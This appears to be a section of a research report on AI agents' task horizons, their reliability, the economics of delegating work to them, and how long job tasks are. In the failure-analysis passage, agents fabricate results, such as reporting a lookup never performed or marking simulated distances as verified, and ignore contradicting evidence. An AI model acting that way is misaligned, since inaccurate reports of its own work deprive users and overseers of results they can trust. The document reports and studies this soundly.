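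METR runs each task only about six to eight times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a better than even chance of succeeding six times out of six. The third of tasks that GPT-5 solved in every run therefore probably includes some that it would fail one time in 10 or 20. METR's runs also repeat exactly the same task. Next month's sales report will have new figures and perhaps a new spreadsheet layout, so last month's success is weaker evidence than it would be if the task were identical.

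### How reliable people are on the same tasks

An agent that fails half the time may still be useful, since the professionals METR hired as testers did little better. They succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the tasks of a minute or more, and often in fewer than half on the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a human 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, using the same method as for the agents. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours would be eight times as long as the testers'.

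Kwa and colleagues have good reasons not to believe the human figure. METR paid the testers for up to eight hours on a task, so their horizon ought to be around eight hours. But it also paid bonuses for success and speed, so testers could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to a more promising task. Some testers lacked the expertise for their task. Others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. None of this shows that a competent person can't do the task, and these explanations don't apply to an agent's failures.

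On single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. Companies rely on experienced professionals for much longer tasks, although this result, taken literally, would mean that such professionals are 95% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Part of the reason for the difference is that people at work notice most of their slips and correct them before anyone else sees the result, whereas the first answer to METR's multiple-choice questions was final.

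Not every human failure should be discarded, though. Some tasks may involve guesswork that a person and an agent would be equally likely to get wrong, and if human failures are more often the fault of the task than of the person, the agent deserves the same allowance. An employer would need to compare the agent with an employee who knows the job and has to live with the result, but METR's timings don't show how often such an employee would fail at a four-hour task.

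Human success also falls more slowly with task length than agents' success does. People succeed at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If their chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, they would succeed at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but Ord read more than 20% off METR's chart. He suggested that people may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR's human results combine strong and weak testers, which would slow the decline even if nobody repaired mistakes.

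### How one early error spoils a long run

Suppose the sales analyst's agent opens the northern office's file first and reads figures given in thousands as single units. Every total, comparison and sentence that depends on the file is wrong, even if the agent does everything else perfectly. In a longer task, more work depends on the early steps.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such errors in the complete records of 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. They traced each failure to the earliest error that contributed to it. At the median, that error came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. The most common errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as a lookup that an agent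 reported but never performed.

In 72% of the runs (68), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Someone or something raised an alarm in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief.

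Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, then sent its question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

The study's main limit is that its sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents make an early error and recover. Claude, a language model, labelled the runs, and no human has yet checked a sample of its labels. On the 88 runs that people had labelled before, Claude's starting point was within one step of the human choice in 59%, and where they differed, Claude's was usually earlier. Choosing the earliest contributing error also pushes the median towards the start. Many of the runs were short, and the agent systems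 are older.

Recovering from errors may matter as much as avoiding them. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, an agent that makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs none completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Repairing half of the errors would raise that to 61%, and repairing nine in ten would raise it to 90%. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, so the tests are lenient in this respect. In real work, an agent may have sent an email or paid an invoice before anyone notices the mistake.

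Unlike success curves, records of individual steps can also show whether an agent's risk of failing at each step falls during a run. So far they suggest that it rises. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a failure rate that accelerates during a run. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which made the same steps harder when they were part of a longer task.

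These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing office work. But Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, and the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long job may therefore restore some of the reliability of a short one, if someone has made sure the first half is right.

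## Why might an assistant limited to one-hour tasks take over little work?

In the spring of 2025, the best agents could complete about half of METR's one-hour software tasks. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing their own. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Anson Ho (2025) asked why. One possible answer is that an assistant limited to one-hour tasks would take over little of anyone's work. The limit still matters for the much stronger agents of late 2026 when the work has to be reliable, because even an agent with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks reaches 95% only on tasks shorter than an hour.

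### Two versions of the claim

The claim has no obvious original author. It can mean that few valuable tasks are self-contained and take an hour or less, or that plenty of tasks are that short but handing them over takes about as much effort as doing them.

Benjamin Todd argued for the first version in a 2025 discussion of METR's results. He thought AI had automated so little office work because most valuable work doesn't consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks. People have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with colleagues and keep projects going for days or weeks. Even getting a shelf put up involves choosing a place and a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing on a price and checking the result. Each step could take less than an hour, but the steps depend on each other, so the job is closer to one long task than to five short ones.

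Gwern's 2024 essay *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* made the second version of the argument before METR had introduced its measure. Gwern suggests asking whether you could give the job to a capable person who worked for free but had no memory of you and could communicate only by email. If you couldn't, something other than a lack of intelligence stops an AI from doing it. Even famous people with very little time never outsourced most of what they did. Some companies that supply remote assistants make new clients fill in questionnaires and take a short course on how to use an assistant before assigning them one.

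Gwern's own example is a short essay on why cats bite people who are stroking them. It took an hour or two to write, and the language models of the time contributed less than 5% of its value. To do more, they would have needed Gwern's notes, earlier essays, writing style and formatting rules, and once Gwern had supplied all that, little work would have been left. Those models are long out of date, but a human assistant would have had the same problem.

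An assistant limited to one-hour tasks might take over little work because short tasks are rare, or because they take a lot of effort to hand over. If they are rare, measurements of how long job tasks take should show it, and agents that can handle longer tasks should be able to take over much more work. If short tasks are common but hard to hand over, the same measurements will overstate how useful a one-hour assistant is. Giving it access to files and conversations might then help more than enabling it to handle longer tasks.

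### Short tasks that depend on everything else

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, looked at several kinds of email received over the previous year and listed what had kept an AI from answering them. To answer a message about a possible job, the AI would have needed to know whether Ho was interested and when Ho was free. A follow-up about a project referred to an earlier conversation that the AI hadn't heard. People who asked for advice about Epoch's kind of research wanted to hear from somebody who knew what it was like to work there. Only a request for feedback depended mainly on expertise, which models have improved at a lot since then.

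In most of these cases, the AI could write the email but didn't know what to write. Answering the job email might take five minutes, but only because Ho has already spent much longer thinking about what to do next. Timing the reply would count only those five minutes. Ho calls such tasks "bundled" because they are hard to separate from the work around them, and cites Ajeya Cotra's interviews with AI researchers as evidence that software work has the same problem. METR similarly says that even an eight-hour horizon on its own tests wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because jobs can involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

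Some short tasks are hard for agents. In METR's comparison of different fields, horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because the models had poor vision. This is a third explanation for Ho's puzzle, and it should matter less as models improve, but even a very good model would still lack the context.

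The amount of checking a task needs also depends on its place in a longer job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. In the model, a person has to check the output of a single AI step before going on, but when AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist puts the same effort into checking a report whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it, although AI is less likely to get both right.

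Suppose three consecutive steps would each take a person 20 minutes, every check takes ten minutes, and the person redoes by hand any work that fails its check. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, handing over the steps separately takes 33 minutes of human time on average, 30 of them for checking. Handing over all three together takes less than 19 minutes, even though the chance that everything is right falls to 86%. This advantage disappears if the agent gets each step right only 70% of the time, when handing them over together takes 49 minutes and handing them over separately takes 48. A short task between two steps that only a person can do can't be combined with them, so it needs its own check and gains the least.

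The assumption that a longer chain is no harder to check seems optimistic. A reader may not be able to tell from the finished report that the agent misread a file at the start. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an early error could go unnoticed for a long time.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for this pattern in actual use. They combined ratings of which O\*NET tasks AI can speed up with records of which tasks people give to Claude, and put the tasks of each job in order. The tasks people gave to AI came in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were more likely to go to AI in jobs where the neighbouring steps did too. Workflows where the steps suited to AI were scattered used AI for less of the work than workflows with the same share of suitable steps grouped together.

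This supports the bundling argument, but it doesn't prove that the effort of checking is the cause. People could also give neighbouring steps to AI together because those steps often use the same software and data. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the economists had a language model supply it. But they also found the unbroken runs in a collection of business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

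### When handing over a task saves time

The second version of the claim can be written as a condition. Let T be the number of minutes the owner of a task would need to do it herself. B is the time she needs to brief the agent, C is the time she needs to check the result, p is the chance that the result is acceptable, and F is the time she needs to repair a failure. On average, delegation saves time if

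B + C + (1 − p)F < T

The table applies this to three invented cases, with all times in minutes.

| Task | T | B | C | p | F | Average time spent when delegating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply to an email | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.95 | 10 | 11.5 | loses 1.5 |
| A one-hour task | 60 | 15 | 10 | 0.8 | 60 | 37 | saves 23 |
| A day's work | 480 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 480 | 330 | saves 150 |

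In each case F equals T, meaning the owner has to start again after a failure, so the condition simplifies to B + C < pT. Briefing and checking take 11 minutes for the email, so delegating it would waste the owner's time even if the agent never failed. The one-hour task is worth delegating if the agent succeeds more than 42% of the time, and the day's work if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. An agent that fails at four out of five day-long tasks would still save a little time, as long as failures do no harm and the owner catches them all.

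The result depends most on the assumption that briefing and checking time grows more slowly than task length. The day's work is 48 times as long as the email, but its briefing and checking together take only about eight times as long. If they took 48 times as long, delegating the day's work would lose time too. The assumption is plausible for a program with clear requirements and automatic tests, but less so for a market analysis, where the owner may have to retrace much of the reasoning to judge whether to trust it. With the other numbers unchanged, the day's work is no longer worth delegating once checking takes three and a half hours.

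T is also the time the owner would take to do the task herself, which can be much shorter than the length METR lists. If the owner of the day's work knew the project well enough to finish it in an hour and a half, briefing the agent and checking its work would take her just as long, so even a perfectly reliable agent would not save her time.

The condition leaves out failures that the owner doesn't notice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes them in a model of a worker who decides both how often to delegate and how carefully to check. A delegated task is done correctly if the agent succeeds, or if the worker notices the agent's failure and then does the task correctly herself. If a worker gets a task right 95% of the time and an agent gets it right 80% of the time, delegating without checking lowers her success rate to 80%. To bring it back to 95%, she has to catch 79%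 of the agent's errors.

Careless checking saves time at first but lets errors through. If the owner of the day's work misses one failure in ten, her average saving rises from 150 minutes to 174, because she doesn't repair the failures she misses. But one result in 20 now contains an error she doesn't know about. These errors cancel out the whole saving if the average loss from each is equivalent to 58 hours of work, which it might well be for a payment to the wrong account or a false figure in a published report.

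*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, lists properties of tasks that matter for delegation, and three of them correspond closely to terms in the condition. How much a task depends on history and surroundings affects B, how easily someone can verify the result affects C, and whether someone can undo the effects affects F. For example, ten minutes of work on an email can be much harder to repair if the agent sends it instead of leaving it as a draft, because sending can't be undone. The researchers expect that monitoring an agent on some high-stakes tasks will cost so much that delegating to a person is cheaper.

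In the invented cases, the one-hour task is worth delegating. Eight separate one-hour tasks would save 184 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for a single eight-hour task, because the agent is more reliable on shorter tasks. The condition therefore gives no general reason to think that hour-long tasks are too short to delegate. An assistant limited to them could save a lot of time for anyone whose work came in separate one-hour pieces, each needing 15 minutes of explanation.

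But the agent in the table has an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks. Suppose instead that an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, like the best ones in early 2025. If briefing and checking take the same time as before, and the chance of success follows METR's curve with b at 1, this agent saves five minutes on the one-hour task and loses time on both the email and the day's work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon saves 31 minutes on the one-hour task and 230 on the day's work, but still loses a minute on the email. By this calculation, early 2025 agents took over little work mostly because they failed too often. Better agents have largely solved that problem, but the email still takes too long to explain.

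The savings may also grow more slowly than the horizon. Kwa warns in his note for METR that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work. A higher p in the condition would then come with a higher F.

### Making the briefing cheaper

The email in the table takes eight minutes to explain because the agent starts with no background information. If it could read the owner's inbox, calendar and project files, and had a record of how she answered similar messages, the briefing might take two minutes. Delegating the email would then save four and a half minutes, or an hour and a half a day for someone who answers 20 such emails daily.

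This is probably the best reply to the second version of the claim, and the people who make the claim partly accept it. Gwern thought that even the models of 2024 could probably have written the essay about cats if they could have searched Gwern's notes and added text directly to the website. Ho says that access to a calendar is easy to arrange. Conversations are harder, because somebody would have to record them regularly. That raises security and privacy concerns, and people would have to accept having much of their daily lives recorded. An agent would also need information about what its owner wants, such as which job offers she would consider, and she may never have written that down.

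Software engineers keep more of their work in writing than most people do, but they have a version of this problem too. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2026), asks what it would take for a language model to act like a senior engineer. One possibility he considers is writing down enough of a project's context for a smart model to infer the rest, but the engineer would have to do this again for every new project. The agent is also unlikely to ask for the information. Users expect a few clarifying questions, but Yang says they would be taken aback if a coding agent started asking about partner teams and the organisation's priorities for the next six months.

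Briefing an assistant takes much less time per task if the instructions can be reused. If the worker with 350 six-minute customer emails a week spends ten hours writing instructions and examples, takes a minute to check each reply, and rewrites the 3% that are wrong, she saves 18 hours in the first week and 28 hours in every later week. Briefing time is therefore a serious obstacle only for short tasks that differ from one another, as Ho's emails did. Most of the worker's remaining time goes on checking, which she could reduce by checking only a sample if an occasional bad reply does little harm.

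People already delegate some short tasks routinely. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Fortune (2026) that handing jobs to Claude Code with a chat message had become the standard for modern engineering teams. Two years earlier, when Cognition introduced Devin, an agent that took requests the same way, people had thought the idea futuristic. Levie's company sells software to businesses, so he is not a neutral observer. His example also comes from a field that suits delegation unusually well. A programming team usually keeps its code in one place, where the agent can read it, and often has tests that show whether a fix works, so both B and C are low before anyone writes the message.

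### Cutting a long project into short tasks

Even if most valuable work consists of long projects, perhaps someone could divide them into pieces short enough for the assistant. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that once agents can do tasks of a certain length, a coordinating program could divide a project of any size into pieces they can finish. Beyond that point, the horizon on well-specified tasks should rise sharply. The reader's weak guess was that most tasks could be divided into eight-hour pieces. Todd thought that agents able to do multi-week tasks could probably, with a little oversight, also handle projects of several years, such as writing a PhD thesis.

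Ho objects that work can't be split into ever shorter tasks. If it could, an AI that could do all one-second tasks would be able to run the whole economy, because every project consists of actions that take about a second. Splitting stops working at some length because the person who divides the work has to tell each worker what the others have done, and has to find out which of thousands of tiny steps caused a bad result. The usefulness of a one-hour assistant depends on whether that length is more or less than an hour.

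Cotra suspects that the pieces software work can be divided into take more than an hour. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and hardly anyone could divide it up, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. Writing a simple browser game takes about eight hours. A programmer who works on the rules, the graphics or the controls keeps having to change the other parts, so it is probably fastest for one person to do it all in a day. For a month-long project, a team can write a design document, divide the work into tickets and build the parts at the same time. Projects that would take one person years nearly always can and should be divided in this way. Cotra compares many large software projects to a maths test made up of a hundred 30-second questions, except that each piece of a software project takes a few weeks.

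If she is right, agents with a reliable horizon of 80 hours might be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. Agents limited to an hour couldn't, because most projects can't be divided into pieces that small. The one-hour limit would therefore be more serious than the time spent on briefing and checking suggests, and the benefit of longer horizons could come suddenly, once agents can do the pieces that projects naturally divide into.

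Dividing the project is itself skilled work. Cotra guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole. If a person does the dividing, that uses up a third of the time that delegation could have saved. An agent would need a two-month horizon to do it.

Based on the earlier numbers, a one-hour assistant would save about 15 hours on a 40-hour project split into 40 one-hour tasks, if the splitting took no time. If splitting took a third of the project's length, as in Cotra's guess, it would take about 13 hours and reduce the saving to about two. Even that saving would depend on the pieces fitting together at the end.

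Agents may manage with less careful planning than human teams need. They cost less than people and are more patient, so they could keep far more detailed project records than a human team would, and each agent could read them before starting its part. Cotra thinks these records probably won't fully replace an intuitive sense of the whole project, but might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

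The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from projects with very precise specifications. By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a compiler for the C programming language, and converted a very large game to run on a different system. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Cotra concludes that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like these. At the time, METR's estimate for the best agent on its ordinary tasks was about 12 hours.

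A compiler is unusually easy to build in pieces because its correct behaviour is known in advance. An agent can run a collection of test programs, pick one that fails and repair the compiler until that program works. The next agent can run the tests again to see what remains, without knowing how earlier repairs were made. Because the tests replace most of the briefing and checking, neither takes much time, and an error in one piece is likely to show up before other work depends on it.

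For someone deciding what to delegate, whether tests like these exist matters more than how long the project would have taken one person. The compiler's owner got a working compiler, and months of work, from agents that may have been capable of only a few days at a stretch. Arguably, such a project was never a 100-hour task. If a series of programmers could finish it by working a day or two each and leaving notes for the next, it may only require a horizon of a day or two. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead of how long one person would, which would make the compiler a much shorter task.

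Both sides agree about well-specified projects, since the Redwood reader also limited the prediction to those. Neither settles what happens when no test can show that a piece of the work is right. Suppose the sales analyst must recommend which of the five regional offices to expand. Agents could collect the figures, interview notes and local forecasts in separate one-hour tasks. But what she learns from the first office may change what she needs to ask about the other four, and only someone who has followed the whole project would notice.

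## How long are the tasks that make up jobs?

Short tasks can be very common and still take up little working time. For example, a 40-hour week could consist of sixty 10-minute tasks, ten one-hour tasks and two ten-hour tasks. Of these 72 tasks, 70 (97%) last an hour or less, but together they fill only half the week. A worker who delegated all 70 to an AI agent would still have 20 hours of work left.

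The average task in this week takes 33 minutes. But if a colleague asked her at random moments what she was working on, the tasks she named would average 5.3 hours, because she spends so much of her time on the two long ones. The first average helps estimate how often she would have to brief an agent. The second is more relevant to how many of her hours an agent could take over, but most published figures are closer to the first.

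### How often people do a task, and for how long

To compile O\*NET, the Labor Department asks workers whether they do each task on their occupation's list. Those who do choose one of seven frequencies, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The survey has no question about how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, assumed that all tasks in an occupation take equally long each time. They converted the seven answers into occurrences per year, from one to 2,080, and treated each task's share of the occurrences as its share of working time. By this method, the top three tasks in an occupation take up 31% of working time on average, and the top five take up 46%.

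The assumption of equal lengths would be badly wrong in the invented week, where the 10-minute tasks make up 83% of the occurrences but only a quarter of the time, and the 10-hour tasks make up less than 3% of the occurrences but half the time. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that they may give too little weight to rare but long tasks. To test how much this matters, they recalculated the shares with non-routine tasks taking longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long.

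Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing task lengths in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*. They estimated the daily time spent on a task by multiplying how many times a day workers do it by how long it takes each time. To estimate how many times a day workers do a task, they counted the survey answer "hourly or more" as seven, "several times daily" as two and "daily" as one, converted the rarer frequencies into fractions, and averaged over everyone in the survey.

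Task lengths were harder to estimate. When the researchers asked a language model how long each task takes, the answers often implied more working time than people have. They therefore asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks within each occupation. They discarded pairs that the model couldn't decide or rated as equal, along with answers it gave with less than 70% probability, and used the remaining comparisons to rank the tasks by length.

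To turn the rankings into hours, they used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of constraints. If task i occurs fᵢ times a day and takes wᵢ hours each time, the main constraint is

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = 7

The total is seven hours instead of eight to leave room for breaks and for work that O\*NET doesn't list. Each task must also take longer than the next one in the ranking by at least a fixed margin. Of the solutions that meet these conditions, the program picks the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

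Very different task lengths can satisfy these constraints. Suppose a job consists of seven messages a day, two meetings a day and one report a week, and that a report takes longer than a meeting and a meeting longer than a message. A five-day week of seven-hour days could then consist of 15-minute messages, one-hour meetings and a report of 16 hours and 15 minutes, or of half-hour messages, one-hour meetings and a report of seven and a half hours. The report takes up 46% of working time in the first case and 21% in the second.

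Real occupations have more tasks, and therefore more constraints. In 64% of occupations, the constraints could not all be satisfied at once, so the researchers dropped parts of the ranking, starting with the shortest tasks, until a solution existed. They then searched for the solution that met the remaining constraints but differed most from their own. Across the 876 occupations, the average difference was about as large as moving an hour a day from one task to another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this small, but it is a seventh of the working day.

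The researchers also checked the rankings with human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. After they removed people who failed comprehension and attention checks, 10 or 11 workers remained in each occupation. The workers compared pairs of tasks, as the model had done, and the researchers merged their answers into one ranking per occupation. The workers' rankings and the estimated ones put 75% to 83% of pairs in the same order. The match was statistically significant in every occupation except customer service, where it narrowly missed significance. Individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking about as well as the estimates did.

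The order of the tasks therefore seems roughly right, at least in these five occupations. But the workers only said which tasks take longer, so the check can't show whether a lawyer's longest task takes six hours or sixty.

### When a few tasks take most of the time

Even rough estimates of how much time tasks take can change how exposed a job looks to AI. In this research, a task counts as highly exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by more than half. For massage therapists, such tasks include developing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. These make up 44% of the job's listed tasks, counting each supplementary task as half a task, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that they take up only 16% of a therapist's working time.

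For actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, the opposite is true. Only 37% of their tasks are highly exposed, but these take up an estimated 89% of their time. They spend most of their hours analysing statistics and calculating premiums. They also negotiate terms, explain contract changes to customers and testify before public agencies, which AI can't speed up as much.

Weighting tasks by time lowers the exposure of most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones. It also moves 11 occupations out of the 25 most exposed. Nine of these are clerical or customer service jobs, where the exposed tasks, such as updating a record or answering a query, are quick. The occupations that replace the 11 include actuaries, economists and statisticians.

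A share of work time alone doesn't show how long a task an agent would have to be able to complete, because many short tasks can fill as much time as one long one. The actuaries' case suggests much of the time exposed to AI is in analysis, where one analysis may take many hours. If so, an agent that can only do short tasks would take over much less of an actuary's job than the 89% suggests.

### What workers say about the length of their tasks

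*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of estimates of how long a single instance of a task takes. They come from a survey that mainly asked workers to judge AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations, but also asked how long each task would take a person. The survey covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 O\*NET tasks. All of the tasks involve text, and a language model had judged that AI could cut the time they take by at least 10%.

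The median task instance takes 2.75 hours, and the mean is 10.6 hours. A tenth of the instances take half an hour or less, and a tenth take 25 hours or more. Most take between one and ten hours, so tasks of less than an hour are a minority even before weighting by time. This supports the view that an assistant limited to one-hour tasks could not do most office work.

The average is almost four times the median because a few very long instances pull it up. In the published figures, the shortest tenth of instances take at most half an hour each and the next 40% take at most 2.75 hours each, so this half of the instances accounts for at most 11% of the hours in the sample.

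Mertens and colleagues collected one or two instances of each task, however often people do it, so these hours don't represent a real working week. Sampling the invented week this way, with one task of each length, would give an average task length of 3.7 hours instead of 33 minutes. This sampling can also distort the share of hours spent on tasks of each length. A half-hour task that someone does every working day takes up about 130 hours a year, far more than a 25-hour task that she does once a year. Weighting the instances by how often they occur would bring the results closer to real jobs, and could give short tasks a much larger share of the hours.

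Task length varies widely between kinds of work. The average instance takes 1.3 hours in healthcare support, 3.2 in office and administrative support, 4.8 in sales, 7.5 in teaching, 13.7 in business and finance, 16.8 in management and 20.2 in computing and mathematics. The middle 80% of the instances in the survey span a factor of 50, though Bouquet and Sheffi thought it unlikely that task lengths differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of that range comes from comparing different occupations, but it still makes the assumption that all tasks take equally long look riskier than their tests suggested.

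The survey also used invented tasks, which GPT-5 wrote as short scenarios containing all the necessary information. This format leaves out tasks that depend on opening files, using particular software or going back and forth with other people. Workers confirmed that the scenarios were realistic and representative, then estimated how long each task would take but didn't do it. Their estimates are better evidence than a model's guess, but weaker evidence than measured times.

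*Sequential coherence a bottleneck in automation*, a hackathon project, relied only on a model's guesses. Its authors had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how long people take to do the O\*NET tasks that can be done remotely, after adjusting the prompt until its answers roughly matched their own estimates for a hundred tasks. By the model's estimates, about 80% of the tasks take eight hours or less. The project concluded that AI's limited ability to keep going on long tasks would not hold back automation for very long.

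That conclusion depends on counting tasks rather than hours. If 80% of tasks take a day or less, the remaining 20% could still account for most of the hours, as the two longest tasks nearly do in the invented week. The 80% figure also leaves out a lot of uncertainty about individual tasks, for which the model gave a lower and an upper estimate. Three quarters of the tasks took a day or less by the lower estimate, while the same proportion took six days or less by the upper one.

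### Why models rate 12-minute tasks as the easiest to delegate

A task's length may also affect whether an agent can do all of it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two Claude models rate all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, an agent has no meaningful role. At the second, AI assists a person who does the task. At the third, which they call partial delegation, an agent does substantial parts alone, but a person has to do an essential step or review and correct the work. At the highest, full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. When the two models disagreed, the researchers used the lower rating.

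The models rated 47.6% of tasks as suitable for partial delegation but only 2.4% for full delegation. They also estimated how many minutes a competent person needs for one instance. The researchers then fitted a curve that allowed the chance of full delegation to rise and then fall with length:

log-odds of full delegation = constant + 0.87 × ln(minutes) − 0.18 × ln(minutes)²

The odds that the models rate a task as fully delegable peak for tasks that take a human about 11.8 minutes. Compared with that peak, the odds are about a third as high for a one-minute task, about 60% as high for a one-hour task, and about 8% as high for an eight-hour task.

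Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that very short tasks are often brief parts of physical work or a conversation, which an agent can't do separately. Long tasks combine many steps, and a single step that needs a person rules out full delegation. This explanation is plausible.

But no agent attempted the tasks, and the same model rated both length and delegability in the same answer. An assumption in the model that long tasks need a person would produce a curve like this whether or not the assumption is true. The researchers advise reading the curve as the models' estimates of task length, not as a measured duration.

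The ratings also depend on the prompt. For the main ratings, the researchers told the model that it was an expert rater of occupational tasks. When they used the standard instructions for Claude Code, which describe the model as a coding agent with tools, the main model rated 57% of a sample of 1,500 tasks as at least partly delegable, up from 38%. People who rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers mostly agreed with them, but rated more tasks as fully delegable. Of the 50 tasks that people rated as fully delegable, the models had rated 42 as only partly delegable. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether someone still had to check the result.

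The 2.4% is too strict a measure for deciding what to delegate, since many tasks that need only some checking and small repairs would fall into the partial category. The 12-minute peak can overstate how much is worth delegating, because the ratings leave out the time spent briefing the agent, which matters most for short tasks.

The researchers also estimate that 35.2% of "task time" in world employment is at least partly delegable. They weighted tasks by importance and frequency, not by the models' estimates of how many minutes each task takes, so the figure isn't a share of hours. A task that takes all day counts the same as an equally frequent and important one that takes five minutes.

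### How many hours are in long tasks

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, weights tasks by the hours they take. The paper asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own development, which depends partly on how much more research work agents could do as their horizons lengthen. For any length T, Tadepalli calculates

share of hours in tasks longer than T = total hours in tasks longer than T ÷ total hours in all tasks

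Only two of the 72 tasks in the invented week take longer than four hours, but they account for 50% of the hours.

Tadepalli applied the formula to two sets of tasks. The first is the 96 tasks in METR's current suite that have human timings, excluding the very shortest. The second is 246 improvements that 16 experienced programmers worked on in their own open-source projects for a METR study in early 2025. The programmers forecast how long each improvement would take and later reported the actual time. The table also includes GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, for which only summary figures on length are public.

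| Set of tasks | Shortest quarter, up to | Median | Longest quarter, from | Longest task | Share of hours in tasks over 4 h | Share of hours in tasks over 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 0.1 h | 0.4 h | 1.3 h | 18.5 h | 74% | 37% |
| Programmers, actual times | 0.7 h | 1.2 h | 2.2 h | 10 h | 32% | 10% |
| Programmers, forecasts | 1 h | 1.5 h | 2.5 h | 6 h | 9% | 0% |
| GDPval | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 605 h | not available | not available |

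As in the invented week, long tasks are a small share of all tasks but a much larger share of the hours. Of METR's 96 tasks, 15 take more than four hours, and they account for 74% of the hours. Of the programmers' 246 tasks, 21 take that long, and they account for 32% of the hours.

Based on GDPval's summary figures, the longest quarter of its tasks accounts for at least 41% of the total hours. Each task in that quarter takes at least eight hours, and one takes 605. The 41% minimum assumes that all the others in that quarter take exactly eight hours and that every shorter task is as long as the quartiles allow.

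None of these sets is a sample of what someone does in a normal month. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems at many lengths, so the 74% depends on how many long tasks it included and managed to time. Its researchers had asked the programmers for tasks of at most two hours, or to split up longer ones, so the share of long tasks in the programmers' set is almost certainly too low. The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks estimated their lengths, and other professionals then reviewed them.

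The programmers underestimated how much time they would spend on long tasks, even though they were experts working on projects they knew well. They expected 9% of their hours to go into tasks of more than four hours and none into tasks of more than eight, but the real shares were 32% and 10%. If the workers in the survey by Mertens and colleagues made the same kind of mistake, long tasks take up even more time than their answers imply.

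To estimate what happens beyond the longest timed tasks, Tadepalli assumes that the share of hours follows a Pareto tail above four hours. This means that it shrinks by the same proportion each time T doubles:

share(T) = share(4 hours) × (T ÷ 4 hours)^(−k)

The best estimate of k, from METR's tasks, is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of T reduces the share of hours in tasks longer than T to 40% of what it was, so an agent whose horizon doubles could take on 60% of the hours in tasks that were previously too long for it. If tasks longer than four hours contain 74% of all hours, tasks longer than 40 hours would contain about 4%.

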